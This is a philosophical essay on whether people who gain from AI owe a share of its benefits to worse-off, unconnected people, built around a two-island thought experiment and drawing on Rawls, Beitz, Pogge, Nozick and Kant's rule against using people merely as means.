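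Critics reply that states also coerce foreigners. Abizadeh (2007), in *Cooperation, Pervasive Impact, and Coercion*, points out that states use force to keep people out. Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel cite the World Trade Organization, which a poor country can't realistically leave because it would lose access to foreign markets. Valentini (2009) also bases her view on coercion, and argues that people in different states owe each other more than assistance but less than fellow citizens do.

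None of this applies to A and B while they are unconnected, because A has never forced anyone on B to do anything. But the islands might soon become connected. If some of B's people sail to A after the discovery and A's coastguard turns them back, A is using force against them to protect its wealth, and if Abizadeh is right, it owes them a justification.

### Cooperating

Some critics of Blake and Nagel doubt that these duties depend on force. If A's government lost its police but people went on paying taxes and obeying the law, they would presumably still owe one another a fair share of what they produced. Andrea Sangiovanni explains this by reciprocity. Nobody on A could have become rich without neighbours who helped maintain a state that protects people from attack and secures their property, so the rich owe those neighbours a fair return. Heaney (2016), in *Revising Sangiovanni's reciprocity-based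 internationalism*, notes that Sangiovanni therefore limits egalitarian duties to people within the same state. International bodies can create further duties, but these concern only the goods that those bodies provide.

Heath (2006), in *On the Scope of Egalitarian Justice*, defends a related view taken from David Gauthier. People who cooperate need a rule for dividing the surplus their cooperation produces, and equality is a natural choice because it gives nobody a reason to object. But nobody has a reason to accept terms that leave them worse off than if they had never cooperated.

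For example, suppose A and B start trading, and this adds 40 to the combined income of one person on A and one on B. If they divide the gain equally, they end up with 1,020 and 30. Full equality would give each of them 525, so the person on A would lose 475 by agreeing to trade. On Heath's view, justice requires them to divide the 40 equally but not to reduce the original gap.

Heath supports this with a case in which we make radio contact with a civilisation much like ours, on a distant planet with half our resources and a lower standard of living. To make the planets equal, we would have to ship a quarter of our resources there, and the shipment would take several generations to arrive. Heath thinks we have no duty to do this, and most people would probably agree. But the transfer is enormous and its recipients don't seem destitute. The case is therefore good evidence that we needn't make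 ourselves equal with everyone we discover, but much weaker evidence that we owe them nothing.

### Sharing an economy

Charles Beitz argued in 1979 that the world economy is already a scheme of cooperation to which principles of justice apply. He started from Rawls's theory, which asks what principles people would choose for their own society if they didn't know their class, talents or beliefs. Rawls thinks they would choose the *difference principle*, which allows economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off group as much as possible. Beitz observed that trade, foreign investment and international financial rules create benefits and burdens that would not exist if every country were self-sufficient. He argued that if cooperation extends across borders, the people choosing the principles shouldn't know their country either. They would then choose a difference principle for the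 whole world, with the world's poorest people as the worst-off group.

Brian Barry doubted that trade could do this. People traded pottery and weapons in prehistoric times, but we don't think the Beaker Folk of Bronze Age Europe and their trading partners formed a single cooperative enterprise. Beitz could answer that modern trade involves much more than exchange, since international institutions set many of its terms. He later put less weight on how much countries trade. He came to think that global principles matter in practice because people can't realistically avoid institutions that shape their lives and that they never agreed to.

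Pogge (1994), in *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples*, also bases global egalitarian duties on political and economic interdependence. It hardly matters whether someone is born in Kansas or Iowa, but it matters a great deal whether they are born in Mexico or the United States, and Pogge thinks Americans have to be able to justify this difference to a Mexican. He proposes taxing the natural resources each country extracts and giving the proceeds to the world's poor. Saudi Arabia would pay the tax on its oil, but higher prices would pass part of the cost on to importers such as Japan. The poorest countries would receive the money as an entitlement, so they wouldn't owe a donor political favours.

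### Rawls's duty of assistance

Rawls himself rejected a global difference principle. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he imagines representatives of different peoples, roughly societies with their own governments, choosing rules for their relations without knowing how large or rich their own people is. They agree on eight principles, including keeping treaties and respecting human rights. The eighth is a *duty of assistance* to peoples whose circumstances prevent them from having a just or decent political system.

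Rawls says this duty has a "target and cutoff point" (quoted in *Defense of Rawls*). The target is a society that can meet its people's basic needs and run its own affairs decently. Once it can, other societies owe it no further transfers, however much richer they are. Rawls also doubts that money will usually be the main form of help, because a society may have plenty of resources but bad institutions. If B needs an income of 30 to run itself decently, A's duty ends once B reaches 30. A's find makes the duty easier to fulfil but doesn't change the cutoff.

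Rawls gives two main reasons for the cut-off. He thinks that a people's wealth depends mostly on its political culture and institutions, and that we should respect its choices about saving, education and population. If one people grows richer by saving more, it would be odd to make it compensate another that was free to do the same. *Defense of Rawls* adds that a people can live independently in a way that an individual in a modern society cannot. A people's self-respect depends more on governing itself than on being as rich as its neighbours, and the global institutions needed to enforce a difference principle might threaten its self-government.

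The argument from choice has two weaknesses. A child on B has chosen nothing, and even adults may be poor because of policies they had no say in, since Rawls includes some undemocratic societies among those whose decisions we should respect. The argument also doesn't fit the islands very well, because differences in political culture might explain why A had 100 and B had 10, but A now has 1,000 because of luck.

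*Rawls' Duty of Assistance*, drawing on Valentini, points out that a duty of assistance also presupposes that we know who owns what. To say that A assists B is to assume that what A gives away belongs to A, and luck egalitarians and Beitz question whether all of it does.

### Natural resources without trade

Beitz had another argument for redistribution, which applies even if societies are self-sufficient. Some countries have more natural resources than others, and nobody did anything to deserve them. People don't deserve their talents either, but a talent is part of the person who has it. Someone can take pride in playing the piano well in a way that they can't take pride in the diamonds in their back yard. Beitz concluded that everyone has an equal initial claim to the world's resources. He thought representatives who didn't know what resources their territory contained would agree to redistribute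 some of the benefits, so that every society had a fair chance to build just institutions and meet its people's basic needs.

This would give B a claim on A without any contact between them, but its strength depends on what A found. If it was a deposit of a rare mineral needed for AI chips, B's people have an initial claim to part of its value, although Beitz would allow A something extra for the work of digging it up. If it was an idea, the argument is less convincing, because A can use an idea without leaving any less for B. It is also unclear how much B could ask for. The aim of meeting basic needs suggests a claim that ends once B's basic needs are met, while an equal claim to resources suggests a larger transfer.

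Rawls replies that political culture matters more than resources. Some evidence supports this. Beitz later acknowledged that developing countries with many natural resources have tended to grow more slowly than those with few, perhaps because easy exports reduce the pressure to build industry. But international rules also shape political culture. In later work described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pogge points out that international law lets whoever controls a country sell its resources and borrow in its name, which rewards people for seizing power. He concludes that rich countries are harming the poor by upholding such rules, not merely failing to help them. Critics doubt that these rules cause as much poverty as he thinks.

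We can decide what A owes without settling that dispute. Even if resources explain very little of real countries' wealth, we can stipulate that a mineral deposit made A rich and ask whether A may keep all of that wealth. Rawls would still say yes, as long as B had reached the cut-off.

### Institutions that turn luck into advantage

Kok-Chor Tan (2012) combines luck egalitarianism with a concern for institutions. He thinks injustice arises when institutions turn luck, including where someone is born, into advantages for some people over others. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that states presuppose a global order when they expect others to respect their sovereignty and territory. He adds that people subject to that order can reasonably reject it if it makes their prospects depend on arbitrary facts about them.

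The islands had no common order before they made contact. A's laws turned the find into wealth for A's people, but B's people weren't subject to A's laws, so on Tan's view they suffered a misfortune and not an injustice.

The discovery may quickly change this. If A's people say the windfall is theirs and B's people must not take it, they are asking B's people to respect a rule of ownership. That rule leaves A with 1,000 and B with 10 because of where the find happened to be, and B's people could reasonably ask why they should accept it. But if merely claiming property against strangers is enough to create a shared institution, almost any two groups that know about each other will have one, and Tan's view becomes hard to distinguish from ordinary luck egalitarianism. If a shared institution requires settled rules that both islands recognise, B has no claim until those rules exist.

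### Who contributes to AI

In the real world, very few people are as cut off from AI as B is from A. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Global Justice* (Sahebi and Formosa, 2025) describes how AI depends on minerals, data and labour, much of which comes from low- and middle-income countries. Mining the minerals used in hardware can damage the local environment. Some workers who help build AI systems earn low wages, and some find the work traumatic.

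The same article cites an estimate by Hickel and colleagues that low- and middle-income countries lost $242 trillion between 1990 and 2015, thirty times what they received in aid, because rich countries appropriated their resources and labour. The figure depends on a judgement about what fair prices would have been, and it covers the whole economy, so it can't be used to work out how much AI firms owe anyone.

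Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's argument from the tree of knowledge bases claims on such contributions. It has a historical part and a part about the present. The historical part begins with the stock of knowledge that people have built up since they first made tools. AI depends on this stock, which includes the logic of Leibniz and Boole. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh see science as a practice that many generations have sustained for their common benefit. One of its norms, which the sociologist Robert Merton called communalism, is that those who draw on the common stock should add to it.

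Publishing research is one way to do this, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think it may be too little, and sometimes too dangerous. A firm that can't safely publish a design can still provide useful services. It can also spend some of its returns on the health and education of people who might contribute later, including those who would have become inventors if they had grown up with the means.

Nozick denied that merely receiving a benefit obliges people to contribute in return. He imagines that your neighbours set up a public address system and take turns to entertain everyone. You have enjoyed listening, but he thinks this doesn't oblige you to give up a day when your turn comes. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI firms collect public knowledge on an industrial scale to train their systems and make money from the results, rather than just happening to overhear it. Much of that knowledge also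 exists because of enormous public spending. Nozick was mainly concerned with duties that others may enforce, so even if he was right, fairness might still require a contribution.

Another objection is that AI developers never chose to join this practice, because they were born into a world that already contained it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that people disagree much more about whether we may force someone in this position to contribute than about whether it would be fair for that person to contribute.

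This seems to be a good answer to Nozick, but it leaves open who should receive the contribution. Someone who makes a fortune from what she read in a free library may owe something to the library or to future readers, but it doesn't follow that she owes something to everyone who is poor. Leibniz and Boole are dead, and a farmer in Malawi is no more obviously their heir than a shareholder in California is. If we go back as far as the first tools, everyone's ancestors may have contributed, but then people's claims would rest on their ancestry, which is an odd basis for fairness.

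The part about the present avoids this problem because it concerns living people. Building AI takes educated workers, power grids, transport, trade and data from the internet. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think everyone who helps provide these things should get something back. Firms already pay wages, taxes and suppliers, but they may not pay enough, particularly to miners and others at the far end of supply chains.

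Gabriel and Kasirzadeh consider people who may not have contributed to AI, such as fishers, farmers, young children and remote islanders. They make the practical point that nobody can trace all the contributions, and also suggest that natural resources might belong to humanity in common. People who contributed nothing would then still be entitled to a return on the metal in the chips. This is close to Beitz's resource argument, and the return might be small, since the metal is only a small part of what makes AI valuable. For young children, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh suggest investing in the future of the knowledge system.

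If a firm has a fixed sum to give and divides it equally among everyone because it can't identify the contributors, a miner whom it underpaid gets no more than someone who contributed nothing. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh allow unequal shares, but setting them fairly would require some of the information they say we can't get.

### Who lives under the rules of the world economy

The argument from global economic institutions doesn't depend on who helped to build AI. It goes roughly as follows:

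1. Principles of justice apply to institutions that organise cooperation, coerce people and deeply affect their lives without their consent.
2. The world economy does all of these things.
3. It falls short even of undemanding standards of justice, since about 650 million people are hungry and 150 million children are stunted.
4. Those who take part in an unjust system share a responsibility to correct it, especially if they benefit from it or have the power to change things.
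5. The holders of advanced technology benefit from the system and have that power, so they should use the technology to help.

Beitz and Pogge more or less accept steps 1 and 2, but Nagel would reject them because the world economy isn't run in everyone's name. Figures for hunger aren't enough to establish step 3, because a war or a bad government can leave people hungry even under fair international rules. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh therefore also point to particular practices, such as trade rules that protect industries in rich countries and expose those in poor ones.

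If these rules are unjust, the obvious remedy is to change them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly argues that if the World Trade Organization wrongly forces bad policies on poor countries, it should stop, and that we don't need a principle of equal shares to see why. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply, as they do about birthplace, that the responsibility passes to others when governments fail to act. This is a plausible account of what AI firms should do in the meantime. But sharing AI would then be a substitute for fairer rules, and the case for it would weaken if governments made the rules fairer.

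This argument covers many people who contributed almost nothing to AI. About two billion people have no internet access, so few of them have probably written any of the text that firms train their models on. But a farmer among them who sells nothing abroad may still pay more for fertiliser when world prices rise, or live under a government that stays in power by selling minerals.

Truly isolated groups are rare. The people of North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, who drive visitors away, are about as close to B as any real community. They have presumably contributed nothing to AI, and they don't trade. Yet India claims the island and forbids outsiders to land there, so even they live on a state's territory. It would be strange if this alone gave them a claim to a share of AI's benefits. Relational theorists could reply that India's claim to the island isn't the kind of connection they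 mean, but they would then have to accept that the most isolated people have the weakest claims. Such people might still have a complaint if AI put them in danger, since that would be another way of affecting them.

### Adding one link at a time

To see which connections matter, we can go back to A and B and change one thing at a time.

Suppose first that a chest of B's books once drifted to A, and that A's engineers trained their AI on them. The islands still don't trade or share any rules, so most relational views have the same implications as before. But the tree-of-knowledge argument now supports a claim for B's people, because they contributed to the AI. A's copying took nothing from them, but A actively used their work and grew rich partly as a result. If the books were only a thousandth of the training data, though, B's claim may be very small.

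Now suppose that A uses no books from B but buys the minerals for its chips there. B has contributed again, but this time A has paid, so the question is whether it paid enough. Heath would have the islands divide the gains from trade equally. Beitz would see the beginnings of a common economy if the trade was large enough to matter to both islands, while Barry would see only trade. B would have to pay Pogge's tax because it extracts the minerals, but it would get the money back as the poorer island. A would bear part of the cost through higher prices.

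Finally, suppose there are no books or minerals, but one treaty, enforced by a tribunal, sets the terms of all trade between the islands, and B can't realistically leave. Beitz and Pogge would now say that the rules must be fair to B's people, and Tan could object if the rules turned A's luck into a lasting advantage. Sangiovanni would require a fair division of whatever the treaty itself provides. Blake and Nagel would still see no duty of equality, because a treaty is not a state. Rawls would want the islands to negotiate as equals, so he could object to the gap if A used its wealth to dictate the terms, but not to the gap itself.

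| What the view requires | A trained on B's books | A buys B's minerals | One treaty governs trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shared state | No new claim | No new claim | No new claim |
| Upkeep of shared public goods | No new claim | Probably none | A fair share of what the treaty provides |
| Cooperation that produces a surplus | No new claim | An equal share of the gains | An equal share of the gains |
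| A common economy | No new claim | Perhaps, if trade is substantial | Rules that benefit the worst off |
| Institutions that turn luck into advantage | No new claim | Only if trade brings shared rules | A claim against the rules |
| A contribution to the technology | A return for the books | A fair price | No new claim |

Rawls's duty of assistance isn't in the table because it doesn't depend on any of these links. B's people can claim assistance if, and only if, they fall below the cut-off.

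### Payment and shares

The table contains two kinds of claim. The first is for underpayment: if A paid B less than a fair price for its minerals, it owes B the difference. If a fair price would have given each person on B 5 and A paid only 2, A owes each of them 3, and would still owe it if B had been the richer island, with an income of 2,000. The second is a claim to a share because one is worse off. B would not have this claim if it were richer, and A might have one against B instead.

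The two kinds of claim can overlap. Poor people often accept low prices because they can't afford to wait for a better offer, so their poverty may be part of why a price is unfair. But paying a fair price would usually leave most of the gap. With 3 more each, B's people would have 13 (assuming the 10 includes what A had already paid them), and A's would have 997.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh explain fair reciprocity by quoting the philosopher John Broome, who says that stronger claims require more satisfaction than weaker ones, but that weaker claims still require some. If we apply this to contributions, everyone who helped to build AI should get something, and those who helped most should get most. This may not favour the poor. Most people in rich countries use the internet and most people in the poorest countries don't, so a large part of the online text used to train AI presumably comes from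 people who are fairly well off. If AI firms paid everyone what their contribution was worth, an American programmer who had spent years answering questions online might receive far more than a farmer in Malawi who had never been online.

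## Whether keeping the benefits treats the worse off as mere means

If A keeps the whole windfall, some people will object less to the unfairness than to the disrespect. A's people seem to behave as if the people of B didn't count. The most famous rule against disrespect comes from Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), which tells us to use humanity, in ourselves and in others, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". We can build an argument about AI on this rule:

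1. It is wrong to treat anyone merely as a means.
2. People who have gained from AI by luck treat those who are worse off by luck merely as means if they keep the benefits to themselves.
3. They must therefore share the benefits.

This argument is a reconstruction. It isn't among the five that Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give, and nobody seems to have set it out in full for AI, although several writers have defended something close to one part of it. It would be powerful if it worked. Egalitarians who think inequality is bad in itself could explain why A has a reason to help, but not why B's people have a complaint if it doesn't. People clearly do have a complaint when others treat them merely as a means. Kant also thought the rule against treating people this way had no exceptions, so A couldn't excuse itself by pointing to how much it would have to give up.

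Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because the obvious remedy for using someone is to stop, which need not involve giving them anything. But the second premise has a more serious problem.

### What it takes to use someone

We often use other people without wronging them. In one of Kant's examples, a client uses a mason to build a house and the mason uses the client to earn money. So we need to know what counts as using someone and when it becomes *merely* using them.

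In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means*, the philosopher Samuel Kerstein proposes that we use someone if we deliberately do something to or with them to achieve an end, and intend their presence or participation to help achieve it. Benefiting from someone is not enough, as Nozick pointed out. A runner who enjoys a passing stranger's singing doesn't use the stranger. An usher who pushes a spectator aside to reach a falling child doesn't use her, because she is in his way and he doesn't intend her presence to help. A pilot who bombs enemy soldiers and foresees that bystanders will die doesn't use the bystanders either, though he may wrong them terribly.

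Kant's main example of *merely* using someone is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it when he knows he never will. The lender can't agree to what he is really doing because she doesn't know about it. Philosophers have drawn different tests from this case. Onora O'Neill asks whether the other person had a real chance to refuse, which deceit and coercion both take away. One difficulty for this test is that a passer-by who gives CPR to an unconscious jogger does nothing wrong, even though the jogger has no chance to refuse.

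Kleingeld (2020), in *How to Use Someone ‘Merely as a Means’*, instead tests the user's reasoning. We use people merely as means if we use them without making our use of them conditional, as a matter of principle, on their actual consent. Suppose a dictator forces prisoners into dangerous medical experiments, and one prisoner happens to be willing because he thinks the results will save many lives. The dictator doesn't care whether he consents, so on Kleingeld's account she uses him merely as a means too. The passer-by who helps the jogger passes the test, because he is trying to save her and isn't using her for anything.

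Parfit's *On What Matters* (2011) takes the word "merely" more literally. We treat someone merely as a means if we use them and also regard them as a tool, ignoring their well-being and moral claims. Parfit imagines a gangster who regards a barista this way but pays for his coffee. The gangster's attitude is terrible, but he does nothing wrong in buying the coffee. So on Parfit's definition, the first premise of the argument is false.

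### A does not use B

All of these tests apply only when one person uses another, and A does not use B. A's people made their find, built their AI and grew rich without help from B. If B had disappeared a century earlier, A would still have the same 1,000. Since A doesn't use B's people as means, it can't be using them *merely* as means, however selfish it is.

Parfit also considers a looser rule against coming close to treating someone merely as a means, which involves giving too little weight to their well-being or moral claims. A's attitude to B sounds a lot like this, but as Kerstein explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Treating Persons as Means*, a person comes close in this sense only if they also treat the other as a means.

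Kleingeld makes the same point with a drowning man. Someone who could easily save him but walks on does something very wrong without using him. In the *Groundwork*, Kant also gives the example of a man who refuses to help anyone in need, and denies that this man uses others merely as means.

The second premise may sound plausible partly because of how translators have rendered Kant. In the influential English translations by H. J. Paton and Lewis White Beck, we must never *treat* humanity merely as a means, but Kant's verb in this passage means *use*. We can treat people as things just by thinking of them in a certain way, without using them. If A's people think of B's people as they think of rocks, they show contempt, which Kant condemned as a different wrong.

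Onora O'Neill has suggested a wider reading, on which we use others as mere means if we act on a principle that the people affected couldn't accept. A would break the rule on this reading, because a hungry person on B can't accept the principle of never helping anyone, just as a drowning man can't. Kleingeld objects that this reading applies the word "use" to cases where nobody uses anybody. It also makes the argument less interesting, because "A uses B merely as a means" would then mean little more than "A ought to help B".

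A could use B's people by helping them. Kleingeld describes a man who roams the parks looking for unconscious joggers to revive, only because he wants to be famous. He uses each jogger merely as a means to his fame, although reviving her is the right thing to do. A firm on A that ships medicine to B purely for the publicity uses B's people in the same way. Kleingeld's account therefore has the odd result that A can use B's people merely as a means when it sends them medicine for a bad reason, but not when it sends them nothing.

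### Rawls on gains that leave others behind

In *Distributive Justice*, Rawls (1968) interprets Kant so that treating people as mere means doesn't require using them directly. He applies the idea to the "basic structure" of society, its main institutions and how they fit together.

Suppose a society has to choose between two sets of rules. Under the first, half its people would have an income of 100 and the other half 20. Under the second, the richer half would have 70 and the poorer half 30. If we treat income as well-being, a utilitarian prefers the first, because the average is 60 rather than 50. Rawls thinks this choice requires the poorer half to make do with 20 so that people who are already better off can have 100, and that it treats the poorer half as means to other people's well-being.

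A utilitarian can reply that she counted everyone's well-being equally, so she treated everyone as an end. Rawls accepts this as one way to understand Kant, but answers that utilitarianism also treats people as means, because it lets gains to the better-off make up for losses to the worse-off. His difference principle doesn't allow this, so he thinks it gives Kant's idea a stronger sense. Rawls repeated the argument in section 29 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971).

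It isn't obvious what this implies for A, because by Rawls's descriptions of the two attitudes, A treats B's people neither as means only nor as ends in the island case. To regard someone as a means only is to be willing to "impose upon him lower prospects of life" so that others can gain more. A hasn't done this, since B's people had 10 before the find and have 10 now. To regard someone as an end is to agree to "forego those gains which do not contribute to his expectations", but A has kept such a gain, its rise from 100 to 1,000.

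Within one society, these descriptions usually apply to the same cases. A law that lets the rich keep a gain also stops the poor from getting part of it, and the poor would have had more under a different tax. In that sense, the law imposes lower prospects on them. But A and B had no common law when A made its find. One could say that A now lowers B's prospects by refusing to share, but only if B's people were already entitled to a share, which the argument was meant to prove.

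Rawls's argument also seems to depend on cooperation. He says his principles are for the basic structure and not for smaller associations, and he warns against treating as typical the case of a wealthy person deciding how to divide his estate among people whose needs he knows. A's people are in almost exactly this position once they learn about B. Rawls also says better-off citizens should accept the difference principle because nobody could have a satisfactory life without a scheme of social cooperation, so they can expect others to cooperate willingly only on reasonable terms. A's people, however, have a very satisfactory life without B's cooperation.

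In his last book, *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls defended the difference principle mainly as a principle of reciprocity. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka 2025) examines this defence. The defence concerns the gains that people can achieve by working together, which Rawls measures from a starting point where everyone has the same.

For example, suppose equal division would give everyone 10, because nobody would have much incentive to train or work hard. High taxes on top earners would give the worse-off group 20 and the better-off group 30. Lower taxes would give them 15 and 60. Both tax systems are better for everyone than equal division. Rawls would choose high taxes, because moving from high to low taxes would benefit the better-off at the expense of the worse-off. Otsuka objects that this reasoning depends on the order in which we compare the options.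 If we start with equal division and move to low taxes first, everyone gains, and the better-off group would lose 30 in a later move to high taxes.

Otsuka thinks the difference principle can still rest on a more personal kind of reciprocity, which depends on whether particular people are better or worse off than they could have been. But if he is right about Rawls, mutual benefit alone doesn't require rich citizens to put poor ones first, even when they all work together. In B's case, it also isn't clear why we should start from equality, since the islands have produced nothing together that they could divide equally. If we start from what each had alone, B starts at 10, and A takes nothing from B by keeping the rest.

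Someone could drop the reference to cooperation and hold that all of us should forgo gains that don't help the worst-off people in the world, which would give B a claim. But this view, though put in Kant's terms, would presumably rest on the luck egalitarian idea that nobody deserves to gain so much from luck when others have so little.

### When AI developers do use people

The objection that A doesn't use B fails if A trains its AI on B's books or hires B's people to label data. We have already asked whether people who contribute to AI receive enough for it. Under Kant's rule, it also matters whether they agreed to contribute.

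It isn't settled whether using someone's writing counts as using the person. Kerstein leaves open whether the rule covers information that comes from people, such as their social media activity, and notes that if it does, it would apply to technology companies. On Kleingeld's reading, Kant requires consent whenever one person wants to use another's powers or property. That requirement might protect B's authors if their books still count as theirs.

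One of Kerstein's examples is rather like training an AI on books. Some young men are lost on a mountain without water. They secretly follow a hiker who knows the way down, because they are embarrassed to need him. They use his knowledge and give him no chance to refuse, but many people would say they don't wrong him. Lina Papadaki suggests that their secrecy matters only if the hiker had a right to decide whether to help. If she is right, we can't say whether A treats authors merely as means until we know what rights they have over how others learn from their work. Unlike the hiker, who loses nothing, a translator may lose their job to an AI trained on their work.

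Consent might not be enough either. Kerstein describes a poor mother who agrees to become a rich man's personal slave if he pays for her children to go to excellent schools. She understands the bargain and he hasn't threatened her, but many people think he is merely using her. Labelling data for low pay is not slavery, but a worker who accepts bad terms because she has no alternative may have a similar complaint. *The Formula of Humanity and AI Use* (2026) applies Kant's rule to workers more broadly and suggests that AI may threaten both some workers' standing as ends and their ability to be useful to others on their own terms.

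*Kant on Being a Useful Member of the World* (Sticker 2025) discusses Kant's view that we have a duty to ourselves to be useful to others. Corinna Mieth and Garrath Williams use this duty to explain why it is wrong for states to bar asylum seekers from paid work. If B's people earned their living by selling services to A until AI replaced them, they might complain that A no longer had any use for them. That could be a serious complaint about exclusion, but it is almost the opposite of complaining that A treats them as mere means.

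Some people have a claim based on use, but it doesn't establish a duty to share the benefits of AI with unconnected people. It belongs only to those whom the developers used, and the remedy is to get their consent, offer fair terms or stop. If A deleted B's books and retrained its AI without them, A might still owe B something for the earlier use, but not a share of its new income. A farmer whose writing and labour played no part in AI would have no such claim.

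### Bearing the risk of someone else's project

Now suppose A's AI has a small chance of escaping control and killing everyone on both islands. B's people then share the danger of a project they have never heard of. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, give the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. If someone builds *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than humans, she will bear her share of the risk. They conclude that fairness requires giving her a share of the benefits in proportion to that risk if things go well.

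Bostrom and his co-authors generalise this into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider compensating people for the risks that others impose on them, especially when nobody could compensate them after the harm, for instance because they would be dead. They also caution that new technology often benefits people who don't pay for it, so innovators might give up useful experiments if they had to pay for all the risks they create and got no credit for those benefits.

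This is probably the closest anyone has come to a mere-means argument about AI, but it rightly appeals to fairness instead, because endangering people is different from using them. B's people are like the bystanders near the bombed soldiers, because the danger to them doesn't help A and A would gladly avoid it. Rawls's phrase fits this case much better than it fitted the find itself, since A imposes lower prospects on B for the sake of its own higher ones. B's people have a complaint about that whether or not we say A treats them as means.

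The risk may be considerable. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks, including cyberattacks, weapons and AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. Even assuming that companies and governments took cost-effective precautions, the experts put the probability of a catastrophic outcome above 5% for each of the 24 risks and above 10% for five. Many safety regulators would call a 10% risk over five years intolerable. Most of these catastrophes would presumably be far less severe than human extinction.

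Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares AI companies to a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks his passengers, and they say no. AI could do far more good than saving five minutes, but it puts eight billion lives at stake, nobody knows the odds, and the companies have not asked the people whose lives they are risking.

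Häggström also discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's "Faust parameter", the highest probability of human extinction that a person would accept for the sake of continued AI development. Aaronson puts his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a number to each new model separately, because if every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

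If A does impose a risk on B, it could share the benefits, ask for consent or stop. Sharing can more than offset the risk. Suppose a woman on B expects to live another 30 years, and A's project has a 1% chance of killing her soon. If A keeps the benefits, she loses an average of 0.3 years, or nearly four months, and gets nothing in return. If A gives her medicines that will add a year to her life provided there is no disaster, she gains 0.99 years on average, which leaves her with a net gain of about eight months.

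This matters for one of the main arguments for taking the risk. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition rather than to Russian roulette, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting for people alive today. Häggström's *full speed ahead* treats the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Even if Bostrom is right, his comparison applies only to people who will receive the cure. For a woman on B who will never receive A's medicines, the project is more like an operation on someone else that might kill her. Anyone who defends the risk as good for existing people therefore has to make sure that B's people benefit too.

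Surgeons also get their patients' consent first. Häggström doubts that informed consent can work in the same way for a technology that affects everyone. If each person had a veto, almost no large project could go ahead, but without one, some people would bear a risk they hadn't agreed to. He thinks AI companies need democratic consent instead, from well-informed voters in elections where AI risk is a central issue. But B's people don't vote in A's elections, so a referendum on A would only show that the people who stood to gain most were willing to impose the risk. Likewise, an election in the United States wouldn't show that the girl in Azerbaijan had consented.

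If the risk is high enough, A has to stop. The taxi driver couldn't make the jump acceptable by paying the passenger fifty dollars. So imposed risk supports a duty to share only if the risk is small enough that A may go ahead but large enough to deserve compensation. Häggström puts the present risk from AI well into double-digit percentages. If he is right, B's main complaint is that A is continuing the project at all, and a share of the profits wouldn't answer that complaint.

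A person's claim to compensation for risk also depends little on being worse off. A millionaire in Oslo has as much to fear from a rogue superintelligence as the girl in Azerbaijan, and as good a claim to compensation. If A paid people what they would demand to accept the risk, the millionaire might get far more, because small sums mean little to him. Equal payments would avoid this and help poor people most, but only because a given sum is worth more to them.

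### Treating people as ends

Kant's rule also requires us to treat people as ends, which takes more than not using them. He thinks we have to promote other people's humanity as an end, and this is why it is wrong to refuse all help to people in need. If A's people can help B and resolve never to do so, they fail to treat B's people as ends. This failure probably explains most of the appeal of the mere-means argument. An objection based on it also avoids the reply that A doesn't use B, because people can fail to treat others as ends without interacting with them.

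But the argument now rests on beneficence, which for Kant is a duty to adopt the principle of helping others. Since this duty is imperfect, A breaks it by never helping anyone, but not by helping the third island, C, instead of B. How B became poor doesn't matter either, because its people are ends whether they had bad luck or preferred fishing to looking for the find.

According to Sticker, Kant thought that in being beneficent we should help people achieve ends they have chosen for themselves, and he opposed deciding what is good for them. Kant also thought it better and more economical to give the poor cash than to provide services that restrict their choices. So if B's people want fishing boats, A shouldn't insist on sending them an AI tutor.

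Loriaux argues in *Kant and Global Distributive Justice* that Kant treats our global duties as matters of right or justice as well as of philanthropy, and gives right a certain priority. On this reading, Kant doesn't leave distant strangers entirely to other people's kindness, but it doesn't follow that B has a right to A's wealth. The best-known right Kant gives foreigners is a right to visit another country without being met as an enemy. If A's coastguard fired on a boat from B, the people on board would have a claim of justice against A, but the claim would be to safe passage, not to a share of the windfall.

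### Whether redistribution uses the fortunate

Nozick used Kant's rule to argue against redistribution. He argued that people are separate individuals, so if we make one person give something up to benefit another, we use the first for the sake of the second. He compared taxes on earnings to forced labour, since taking what someone earned in five hours is like making them work five hours for somebody else. He also objected to Rawls's proposal that we regard the distribution of natural talents as common property. A person's talents are part of that person, and Nozick thought that treating them as a resource for others comes close to treating the person as one.

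Suppose a tribunal made everyone on A give up 10 to double incomes on B. Nozick would say that the tribunal used A's people merely as means. This is a problem for anyone who argues that A treats B's people merely as means by keeping its benefits. The tribunal needs A's money for its plan, whereas A needs nothing from B. So if either side can complain of being used, A has the better case.

The complaint, however, is about force, not about whether A ought to share. If A's people send the money willingly, nobody uses them. But a duty to give doesn't automatically make force acceptable. Kleingeld says that using people without their consent is using them merely as means even if they ought to have consented. For example, Kant's rule forbids tricking an egoist into contributing to a good cause.

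It also matters whether the whole windfall belongs to A. A bailiff who collects a debt doesn't use the debtor, because he only takes what she already owes. Kleingeld takes a similar view of a police officer who arrests escaped convicts. The tribunal is like the bailiff if part of the windfall already belongs to B, but more like the person who tricks the egoist if all of it belongs to A. So we have to decide who owns the windfall before we can say whether redistribution uses anyone, and we can't decide that by applying Kant's rule.

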